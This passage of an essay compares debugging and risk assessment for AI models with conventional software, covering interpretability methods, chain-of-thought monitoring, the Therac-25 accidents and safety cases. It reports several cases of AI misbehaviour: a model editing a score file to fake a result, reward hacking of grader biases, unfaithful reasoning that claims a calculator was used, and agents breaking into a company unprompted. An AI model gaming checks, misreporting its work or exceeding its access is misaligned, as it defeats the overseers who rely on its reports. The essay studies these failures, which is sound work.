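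Attribution scores are still useful for deciding what to check. If most of the credit for a refusal goes to the borrower's postcode, the library can change the postcode and run the letter through the model again. The model's new score is direct evidence of the postcode's effect, even if the attribution method is flawed, but it doesn't explain why the postcode mattered. Low credit for a surname doesn't rule out discrimination either, because the postcode may carry much of the same information.

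### Looking inside the model

Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which should be active at once:

activity ≈ (strength of feature 1 × its pattern) + (strength of feature 2 × its pattern) + …

Its training penalises both poor rebuilding and the use of many features. With enough letters, it could recover the hospital, theft and house-move patterns from the two units in the earlier example. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

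A feature with a sensible label may still play no part in producing the answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They make a similar one to probes, small classifiers used to detect a concept in a model's activity. A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

Lindsey and colleagues went some way towards meeting this objection with attribution graphs. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, by building a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for many of its neurons. An attribution graph shows which of these features influenced which others on the way to one particular output. In the notation of *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the strength of a link from feature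 *s* to feature *t* is

link strength = (activity of *s*) × (influence of *s* on *t*)

The software discards the weak links, and researchers group the remaining features by hand. The result is the closest anyone has come, for a large language model, to the chain of causes that a debugger traces in conventional software.

In their introductory example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model, the team then tested the original. When they suppressed its Texas features and activated its California ones, it answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the original model used the Texas step. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was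 only part of the cause.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured just a small fraction of what the model was doing. They based this estimate on their own judgement, without a fixed standard. The replacement model doesn't match the original perfectly, so each graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so it can show that a word affected the answer but not why the model drew on that word.

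The same researchers also tried the method in a setting more like a real investigation. Colleagues had trained a model with a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automatic graders used in training by exploiting their known biases, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features related to the graders' biases were active in all 100 of the test conversations, whatever the subject, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". But the graph showed that most of the support for chocolate came from other features, which seemed to represent a fixed habit of recommending it in any recipe, so the answer had at least two causes. The team also knew about the hidden goal beforehand, unlike someone investigating a real failure.

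Labelling the features is slow and depends on individual judgement. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling by grouping features with similar effects and having language models write and score descriptions of each group. They report finding groups responsible for a Llama model with 8 billion weights giving harmful advice when tricked.

### A list of unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a tiny change in a model's activity at each layer would affect its final layer, at that point in the text and later, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The average serves as a translation table. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

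score for each token = *W* × *J* × *h*

where *h* is the activity at some layer, *J* is the average effect of that layer on the final one, and *W* is the model's own table for turning final activity into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model produce sooner or later.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model has to state the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the list, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

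The patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Well-practised behaviour seems to bypass these patterns, and the researchers warn that a harmful habit might do the same. The lens also can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader. The researchers don't claim that monitoring with the lens would catch every harmful plan.

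The lens has already been of some use. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The edit was visible without the lens, but the lens also showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes this as a sign of the model's intentions, though the word might instead reflect recognition of the kind of act this was, which is weaker evidence.

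Anthropic also invited outside reviews, which it published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally. He reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and expects it to produce many false positives and miss important things. He says almost no existing method of this kind would meet a higher standard.

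### The model's written reasoning

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is much easier than any of this. But it is hard to know whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, roughly as it had written. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. In another version, it had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Someone who read only the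 written steps would have seen a calculation that seemed to confirm the user's answer.

These are a few selected examples from an old model. The explanations a model gives afterwards can also be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists among Anthropic's reviewers, point to earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers bore little relation to how it actually added them. They compare this with people, who also invent explanations of their own behaviour.

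OpenAI tests written reasoning on a larger scale by having a second model, the monitor, read it and answer a question about what the first model did. In some tests, researchers add a hint to the input, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps the first model took, or whether it was trying to cheat on a programming task. OpenAI's score combines the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor flags and the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly passes. If the two are multiplied, a monitor that flags 80% of the first group and passes 90% of the second scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

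By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower scores at most lengths of reasoning, even in tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter, was more often empty or nearly so, and often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer.

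The gap didn't close in two of the test environments. One of them added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to support them independently of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone reading only the answers would have been better informed than with Sol.

These tests also can't show whether a hint changed a particular answer. Suppose a hint raises the share of "yes" answers from 40% to 60%. The hint must have changed some answers, but nobody can say which ones, because some of the "yes" answers would have been "yes" anyway. The test can show that a model's reasoning often omits a real influence without showing that any particular piece of reasoning is false.

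OpenAI suggests that Astra has less need to write its reasoning down, and does not read the decline as proof of deliberate concealment. Whatever the cause, when a model solves a problem without writing anything, an investigator has no reasoning to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors will need methods that go beyond written reasoning. A 2025 paper whose authors included several OpenAI researchers had already called monitoring such reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

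The design of future models could make their outputs even harder to explain. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped design. Such a design passes activity through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes each token. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the idea so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

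### Explaining one answer and predicting the next

From the faulty line in the late-fee program, the programmer can see why one 65-year-old had to pay and also predict what will happen to every other borrower. With a model, an explanation of one output usually isn't enough to predict others. The hospital's credit in the example letter was 0.5, but mentioning a hospital adds 0.4 to a letter without a doctor's note and 0.6 to a letter with one, and the effect may be different again in other letters. An attribution graph also applies to only a single prompt.

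An investigator can also predict a model's output without being able to explain it. If a chatbot has refused the last 200 letters containing the word "hospitalised", she can be fairly sure it will refuse the next one, even if she has no idea why.

The most convincing explanations pass a test on new cases. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the cosine problem. Their graph implied that the user's suggestion was driving the answer, so they changed the suggestion, and the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number. When they changed the suggestion in the square root problem, the model always gave the right answer. These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, although they cover only two problems.

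Nanda draws a related distinction between finding the variables a model uses and finding the algorithm that uses them. The Jacobian lens finds the variables but not the algorithm. Someone who knows that "spider" was active can guess what the model will do with it, but the guess may fail on an unfamiliar question. In conventional software, a debugger shows both the value of the age and the line that compares it with 65.

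### Is an explanation necessary?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand from the start. An explanation added afterwards is a second, simpler model, and if it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. Her argument is strongest when the data consist of a small number of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure or previous convictions, because a short scoring rule may then be about as accurate as a large network.

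For free text and images, a simple rule is usually far less accurate. The one-weight-per-word waiver model is easy to read, but it can't tell "I was in hospital" from "I was visiting a friend in hospital". Madsen and colleagues, who work for a company called Guide Labs, are trying to remove this trade-off by building a language model that people can interpret by design. Their Steerling-8B has a layer of over 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels just before its output, and the score of each token is an exact sum of contributions:

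token score = contributions of labelled concepts + contribution of everything else

Its developers report an average performance within about 10% of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also report that the design's disadvantage stayed small and fixed as the models grew. These are a company's results for its own product, and the model is far smaller than the leading ones. The sum also explains only the last step. An ordinary opaque network, which makes up most of the model, still determines which concepts are active. If "hospice" should have been active for a letter and wasn't, the developers would be able to identify that error but might not know what caused it.

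Others think explanation matters less than tested reliability. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019, pointing out that doctors often rely on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it works. On this view, a hospital should prefer an opaque model that has done well in a careful trial to a transparent one that misses more illness. An explanation can also do harm if it persuades a doctor to accept a wrong answer.

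The comparison with medicine is imperfect because aspirin stays the same from year to year, while developers update models. Patients and data change too, so an old trial may not describe the current system. Boiten rejects the reliance on testing altogether. He argues that testing can never cover more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and concludes that nobody should use current AI systems for serious applications. That conclusion seems too strong for a model whose errors do little harm and are easy to spot, and Boiten himself accepts such limited uses. His objection is harder to dismiss for rare and catastrophic failures, which neither testing nor current explanations can rule out.

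The kind of explanation that is useful depends on its purpose. To estimate how often the waiver model makes mistakes, the library would learn more from 1,000 freshly checked letters than from 1,000 attribution scores. To find out whether the model relies on something that will soon change, such as the wording of a form, examining the model's internals or altering its input may help more than an accuracy figure. A borrower who appeals against a refusal wants a reason she can dispute. The library can have a clerk reread her letter, but Boiten points out that human reviewers can only work through a case from scratch. The clerk's reasons may be good, but they would explain the clerk's own decision rather than the model's.

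## Does ordinary software not have the same problems?

Programmers can't explain everything a large conventional program does either. The ordinary code around a social network's recommendation models can run to about a million lines, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Reading that code at 1,000 lines a day would take about four working years, and other programmers would have rewritten much of it by then.

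Other problems that are supposedly peculiar to AI are just as familiar to engineers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when the parts of a system interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly, some accidents will happen whatever safety devices people add. Programmers use the word "heisenbug" for a fault that disappears when someone looks for it, often because the debugger changes the program's timing. They write regression tests because updates often break things that used to work. In 1994 the computer scientist David Parnas described how programs "age" when their owners fail to adapt them to new needs, or adapt them badly. Butler and Finelli's limit on what testing can prove was also a result about conventional software. A sceptic can therefore match most of NIST's list with problems that engineers already had.

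### The Therac-25 accidents

Conventional software had nearly all of these problems at once in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or electron beams. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses.

A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had used its radiation therapy machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected the letter. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she switched it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine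 paused. The patient, who died five months later, was supposed to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much.

The fault was a race condition, a timing error in which the result depends on which task finishes first. Several tasks ran at once and shared the same memory, and *Therac-25 software development and design* notes that nothing properly synchronised them. One task read the operator's choice and set the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. Another moved a turntable into position for the chosen treatment. If the operator changed X-ray to electron during those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position, but some of the beam's settings remained those for X-rays, which need a much stronger beam. The program apparently never checked that the turntable and the beam settings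 matched.

Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital began using it again on 7 April, and four days later another patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through the operator's actions with her and discovered that the fault appeared only when someone edited the entries quickly. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

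The danger could grow while the code stayed the same, because the operator typed faster as she gained experience. This was a shift in the distribution of inputs, as described earlier for models. The bug was lethal in the Therac-25, which relied on software for protection. The older Therac-20 had the same bug, but its independent protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. On a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, the only symptoms were blown fuses and tripped breakers, which might occur three times a week when new students used the machine and then stop for months.

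Repairs were not entirely local either. Twice in 1985, AECL believed it had fixed "cursor up" problems, though nobody can tell whether those problems were related to the accidents in Tyler. After those accidents, programmers moved the instruction that clears one variable to a later point in the code. Computing Cases, a collection of teaching material on computer ethics, explains that this solved only part of the problem, because a second race condition needed its own fix.

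Specifications fail in conventional software too. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, which may omit something or mishandle a condition in the environment. They describe the Therac-25 as unusual because it had coding errors.

But once Hager could trigger the fault, AECL could trace it to specific instructions and explain to the American regulator why fast typing mattered. Anyone who understood this could predict which other edits would be dangerous. The usual assumptions had all weakened, but people largely restored them through hard work.

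Leveson and Turner warn against taking too much comfort from fixing one bug, because a badly designed system will have others. AECL also added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software does. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observes that designers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons still often replace such hardware safeguards with software.

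### Surprises from very small programs

Even a small program can surprise people. In July 2026 the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, looked for bugs in Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a short table of rules. One machine with only three internal states seems to add 1 to any number. It gets every number from 0 to 6 right, but it turns 7 into 9 and fails on every number that is one less than a multiple of 8. In binary these numbers end in 111, and the machine writes some wrong digits as it moves back across the tape.

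Another three-state machine gives correct results up to 14 and then turns 15 into 20. A four-state machine gives correct results up to 62 and then turns 63 into 72. Testing the three-state machine on 0 to 14 would find no errors. But it also fails on one number in every 16 after 15, so testing it on 50 numbers drawn at random from a large range would expose the fault about 96% of the time.

Wolfram attributes such surprises to computational irreducibility, which means there is no quicker way to find out what a program will do than to run it. He argues that any program worth running must be irreducible to some degree, because nobody would need to run a program whose behaviour they could completely foresee. That seems too strong, since the library's staff can work out any late fee by hand and still want a program to calculate 12,000 a year. A programmer can also prove that a sorting program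 always puts names in order without knowing what any particular list will look like. Wolfram allows for cases like these, and proves that some of his machines add 1 correctly to every number, but he expects such proofs to become arbitrarily long for more complicated machines.

Wolfram's examples also support the sceptic less than they first appear to. He found the faulty machines by searching all the possible rule tables for ones that seemed to add 1, rather than writing them for that purpose. Training is a more directed search, but it also keeps whatever does well on the examples, with no guarantee about the next case. The machine that fails at 15 is therefore more like a trained model than like the late-fee program, whose author started from a requirement. Wolfram distinguishes bugs of this kind from human slips, such as a missing equals sign. He compares neural networks to trained wild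 animals and doubts that anyone can be sure of what they will do.

### Is AI software at all?

Manheim (2024), in *AI is not software*, rejects the comparison with conventional software altogether. He points out that wedding photographs and video meetings also exist on computers, but nobody tries to improve a bad meeting by debugging it. He argues that a model is likewise something that software produces and runs. It consists of numbers that no person chose, and its developers have no list of required features. When it misbehaves, they usually train it further or reword its instructions instead of going back to the data and code they made it from.

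Readers of *AI is not software* objected that a model runs on a computer and is plainly software in the broad sense. One commenter suggested that an AI system is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry. In a follow-up written with help from the researcher Abram Demski, David Manheim conceded that he had been wrong in that sense. He compared the arrival of learned models to the arrival of software itself. A program is a set of physical states in a machine, but engineers who thought only about circuits would have struggled to write one. They needed new ideas such as variables and algorithms.

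This weaker claim fits the evidence better. Anthropic's server bugs and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o were both "software" problems, but an investigator would not have known from that label that they needed different kinds of repair.

Manheim also answers the point about million-line programs. No one person understands all of a large program, but someone usually understands each section, and the project depends on this. Fifty programmers can divide a million lines between them, but dividing a model's weights between 50 people would achieve very little, because the weights don't come in sections that each do a recognisable job.

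Boiten, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, calls this property by its technical name, compositionality. A system is compositional if engineers can understand the whole from what its parts do and how they connect, without looking inside each part again. Teams can then build and check parts separately and reuse them elsewhere. Boiten argues that neural networks lack compositionality because the entire network takes part in every computation. He accepts that conventional software also lacks it in some respects, since security and computing resource use depend on the whole system, and mathematical methods have had less success with them. The Therac-25's race condition fits this concession, because no task was dangerous by itself.

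Developers can run regression tests after retraining a model, although Boiten claims this is impossible. Researchers have run old and new models on the same cases and found thousands of negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. But developers lack a way to tell which tests a change to the model could affect, whereas a programmer working on conventional software can search for every place that uses a variable she has changed.

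### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position, calling AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society but remains a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Engineers can already control traditional software by giving a program access only to what its task requires (least privilege), making it stop automatically when it passes a safety threshold, and designing it so that people can reverse its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these methods "equally applicable to AI".

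They also argue that organisations are already cautious. They looked at about 50 kinds of application that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most used simple statistical models that people can interpret. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every setting. They give Epic's sepsis model as an example of what can go wrong. It was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on the doctor having recognised the illness first.

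This caution supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how institutions behave, but it also implies that complex models are harder to check than conventional programs. Their claim that safety methods apply equally to both is more convincing for some methods than for others. Least privilege works even if nobody knows why a system acts as it does. Formal verification, or mathematical proof, still needs a specification, and they mention using it to check code that a model has written, which leaves the model itself unverified.

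*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, rejects the view that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. It also argues that gradual effects don't prove AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson similarly objected that AI is abnormal because even its developers don't know its emergent risks. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly disputed his policy conclusions in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting models. Their example is automated tools, which have long found security weaknesses on a scale no person could match. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and learned to use them well.

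That reply is about people who misuse technology. A security tool searches for weaknesses because someone wrote it to do so and chose its target, but nobody had told the agents in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 to break into the company. The incident still partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because applying least privilege more strictly to the shared package service would probably have made the attack much harder.

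### The five assumptions compared

The late-fee program meets all five assumptions described at the start. The table compares a large conventional program with two learned systems. One is a classifier, a large neural network with frozen weights that does the waiver model's job. The other is an agent, a language model that answers letters for the library and can use the library's records and email.

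| Assumption | Large conventional program | Fixed classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has specified the behaviour | Weakens. Written requirements exist but have gaps. | Fails. Old decisions stand in for a rule. | Fails. Staff can list forbidden actions, but not the right response to every letter. |
| People can read the code | Weakens. Nobody knows all of it, but someone can read any part. | Fails. The weights have no readable meaning by themselves. | Fails for the model, though people can read the code around it. |
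| Unchanged code behaves the same | Weakens. New users or equipment can expose old faults. | Weakens. Scores stay the same, but accuracy depends on the letters. | Fails. Its answers usually vary, and its own actions change what it reads next. |
| Testers can trigger a failure again | Weakens. Faults in timing may take weeks to reproduce. | Holds, if the library keeps the letter and the model. | Weakens. Testers need a full record of settings and tool results. |
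| A fix stays local | Weakens. Side effects occur, but programmers can often trace them. | Fails. Retraining can alter any score. | Fails. Retraining can alter any behaviour, including how it uses tools. |

These verdicts are judgements about typical systems. A program might deserve "holds" in several rows if it is well maintained, or fail most of them if it is neglected. Learned systems aren't worse in every respect, since failures are easier to reproduce in the classifier than in the Therac-25.

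### Which differences are only a matter of degree?

Conventional software and AI systems can both behave differently from one run to the next, so the difference is one of degree. Race conditions cause this variation in conventional programs, and a company that runs its own AI model can remove most of the variation in the model's output. Both also have regressions, although developers find it harder to predict where a retrained model will regress. Each kind of system also varies widely in how hard it is to understand. Some old programs are almost unreadable, and researchers have traced parts of what happens inside a language model.

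The lack of a written specification looks more like a difference in kind, but it comes partly from the tasks that people give to models. If programmers wrote the waiver rules by hand, they still wouldn't have an agreed definition of a good excuse. And if the library trained a small network to calculate late fees, it would have a complete specification. Ages from 0 to 120 and delays of up to a year give about 44,000 combinations, which a computer could check in seconds. Nobody would need to understand the network's weights, because the tests would cover every case.

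Learning adds the problem that no person chose the rule the system follows. In a hand-coded waiver program, somebody decided how much a hospital stay should count and can defend or change that decision. A large network's calculation is also definite, but there is no such decision behind it to examine.

The lack of a local repair is probably the strongest candidate for a real difference from conventional software, though a small, readable model can be repaired locally. If a scoring rule gives two points for a hospital stay, the library can raise this to three and list every past letter whose result would change. It can make the same comparison after retraining a large network, but it can't tell from the list of past letters what has changed for future ones. Research on editing models may narrow this difference, so even this one may not be permanent.

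Agents increase most of these differences. They turn small variations in wording into different actions, and users can give them tasks that nobody considered in testing. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois says that a long-running AI task can create new risks as it proceeds and gains capabilities, so an assessment made at the start goes out of date. The race condition in the Therac-25 had no effect until an operator happened to type fast enough, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses in their surroundings and combined the ones they found.

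## What should a risk assessment do differently?

Much of what safety engineers do still works for AI systems, such as asking who could be hurt, limiting where a system may be used and planning for its failure. Methods that start from the failure rates of individual parts work poorly for them.

### Starting from hazards

The best-known of these methods is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An engineer lists each part of a machine, the ways it can fail, how often each failure happens and how that failure affects the machine. For a pump that drips medicine into a patient's vein, one entry might be a battery failure that happens once in 20,000 hours and stops the pump.

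*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits hardware because manufacturers can measure how often parts wear out. Software failures are systematic, so there is no wear to measure. A system can also cause harm when every part works as designed. Machine learning adds a further problem, because developers don't choose what a model learns, even though they choose the training method.

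She recommends starting from hazards, as the US military's system safety standard does. Assessors rate each hazard's severity and likely frequency, and the two ratings together set its priority. She also warns against confusing safety with a system doing what its makers intended. For example, a self-driving car could meet the ordinary requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn, but break a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that forces another driver to brake or swerve sharply.

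Hazards depend on where and how people use a system, so an assessor needs to know its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which it is claimed to be safe. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets. Khlaaf extends it to other AI systems by describing the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (such as training data or an interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors then work through combinations of these. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier is trained on data that underrepresent some groups, and it could miss a cancer when used on a patient who is not white.

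A hospital can assess one use of a general-purpose language model without anyone first assessing the model for every conceivable task. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

Khlaaf's framework needs a frequency for every hazard. Its main weakness is that she leaves how to estimate those frequencies to future research. The framework is therefore better at finding hazards than at ranking them.

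Pan and colleagues would keep FMEA but widen it. Their version covers technical parts, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's behavior, and networks of agents and the people who govern them. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for component defects as long as it is part of a wider analysis, and the widened FMEA is close to being one. Pan and colleagues also cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so an assessor can't simply multiply their separate failure rates.

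### Trusting the model as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, show how much understanding a system's design adds to testing. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, she can give it about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing. If she had also studied the design and was 95% sure before the run that it contained no faults, she can expect about 10*n* more hours without a failure.

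An assessor can't gain enough confidence in a large neural network by studying it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with guards, which are simpler components that can block or override it. The best guards are conventional programs that engineers can check thoroughly. Nuclear power stations already use such layers. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a second steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail.

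Some guards need AI themselves, which limits the approach. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. A conventional guard could brake for any large object, but it might also brake for a cardboard box. To avoid that, a guard has to recognise objects, and engineers don't know how to prove that it will do so reliably.

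Engineers usually justify trusting a system with a safety case, which breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Jackson and colleagues point out that a safety case may omit hazards its writers did not think of, and is not meant to produce a probability of harm. They held a workshop with 22 experts on how to estimate the probabilities of catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control over it, and their September 2026 report mostly lists unsolved problems.

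One problem for risk assessment is a lack of good data. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how likely that ability is to cause harm. Incident reports often omit which AI tools were involved, and expert judgement is slow to collect and prone to bias. Experts have also not agreed on what form a risk model should take, so two teams may study the same danger and produce results that nobody can compare.

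Most current risk models also treat their quantities as independent. A model with 10 quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and even one related pair can change the result a good deal. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous error in 1 document in 500, and the person who checks its work misses 1 error in 10. If the two rates are independent, 1 document in 5,000 goes out with a dangerous error. But language models tend to make plausible errors, which are the kind people overlook. If the checker misses half of the tool's dangerous errors, 1 document in 1,000 goes out with one.

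### A hospital tool that drafts discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and which medicines to take. The model writes each draft from the patient's record, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs it. The hospital expects 20,000 drafts a year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

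The hospital starts with the main claim of its safety case, that signed summaries will contain no more serious errors than they did when doctors wrote them unaided. Clinicians define a serious error as a false statement or an omission that could lead to harm, and they check a sample of old summaries to estimate the existing error rate. Without that baseline, the hospital might reject a tool that makes fewer errors than its doctors.

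Nobody can specify the right summary for every possible record, so the hospital limits the tool to adults leaving general medical wards after a stay of up to 14 days, with notes in English. Ordinary code hides the tool for all other patients. That code can't detect when an adult on an approved ward has a very rare disease, so some unfamiliar cases will still reach the model.

Next, doctors, pharmacists, engineers and a patient representative list the hazards. The severity ratings below use Khlaaf's scale of minor, major, critical and catastrophic.

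| Hazard | Possible harm | Severity | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter still lists a blood thinner that doctors have stopped | Fatal bleeding | Catastrophic | Ordinary code copies the medicines from the pharmacy system, and the model can't edit them |
| The draft omits a scan result that needs follow-up | Late diagnosis of cancer | Catastrophic | Ordinary code shows every result marked for follow-up beside the draft |
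| The draft includes another patient's details | Wrong treatment, loss of privacy | Major | The tool can open only one record at a time |
| Text pasted into the record contains an instruction, and the model follows it | False or missing information | Major | The tool can't send letters or change records |

The team can check its list for gaps against the six kinds of risk that Zhou describes for language models in regulated software. These are factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security breaches, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. The table has nothing on out-of-scope advice, such as a draft that recommends a new drug, or on bias, such as vaguer letters for patients who needed an interpreter.

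The safeguards in the table work even if nobody can explain why the model made a mistake. The safeguard for medicines is probably the strongest, because a medicine list has a definite right answer and the hospital doesn't need a model to write it. But the pharmacy system may be wrong, and the model's account of the hospital stay may contradict the list.

Nobody can tell from the model's weights which records it will get wrong, so the hospital has to estimate an error rate from a sample. It decides to tolerate a serious error in 1 draft in 500, or 40 a year before any doctor's check. If 1,500 randomly chosen records produce no serious errors, the hospital can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate is within that limit. But even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, half the limit, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 1,500 records would be only 22%. The table shows how many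 records the hospital needs if it finds a few errors. It assumes that a clinician takes 15 minutes to check each draft.

| Serious errors found | Records needed to support a limit of 1 in 500 | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 375 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 3 | 3,900 | 975 |

The hospital should choose the sample size beforehand, because a team that keeps adding records until the result looks good may get that result by chance. If it checks 3,900 records and finds three serious errors, the tool barely passes. The test would still provide little evidence about any particular kind of error much rarer than 1 in 500, and it would miss any errors the clinicians overlooked.

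The model can also write a different draft from the same record each time, so the hospital runs 100 of the records ten times each, with the settings it will use on the wards. Software highlights the differences for clinicians to read. If the model omits an important result from one in ten of a patient's drafts, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the omission and ten runs have a 65% chance. The hospital can also use the repeated runs to calculate a consistency score like the one used for agents. This test will still miss some occasional errors, and ten matching drafts can all be wrong.

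The hospital then freezes the configuration it tested, including the dated version of the model, its instructions, its settings and the code that selects parts of the record. Pan and colleagues write that evidence expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. Freezing the model version prevents unannounced updates but not faults in the provider's servers, and the provider will eventually withdraw that version. The contract should therefore require long notice of withdrawal, perhaps six months.

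Because a change to a model can have effects far from its purpose, the hospital also decides in advance which events call for new tests:

- A new version of the model has to go through the whole sample again.
- After a change to the instructions or to the layout of patient records, staff test 300 records chosen to cover the listed hazards.
- Before the tool goes to another ward, the team repeats the hazard analysis for that ward's patients.
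- When a new drug comes into use, staff test the first records that mention it.

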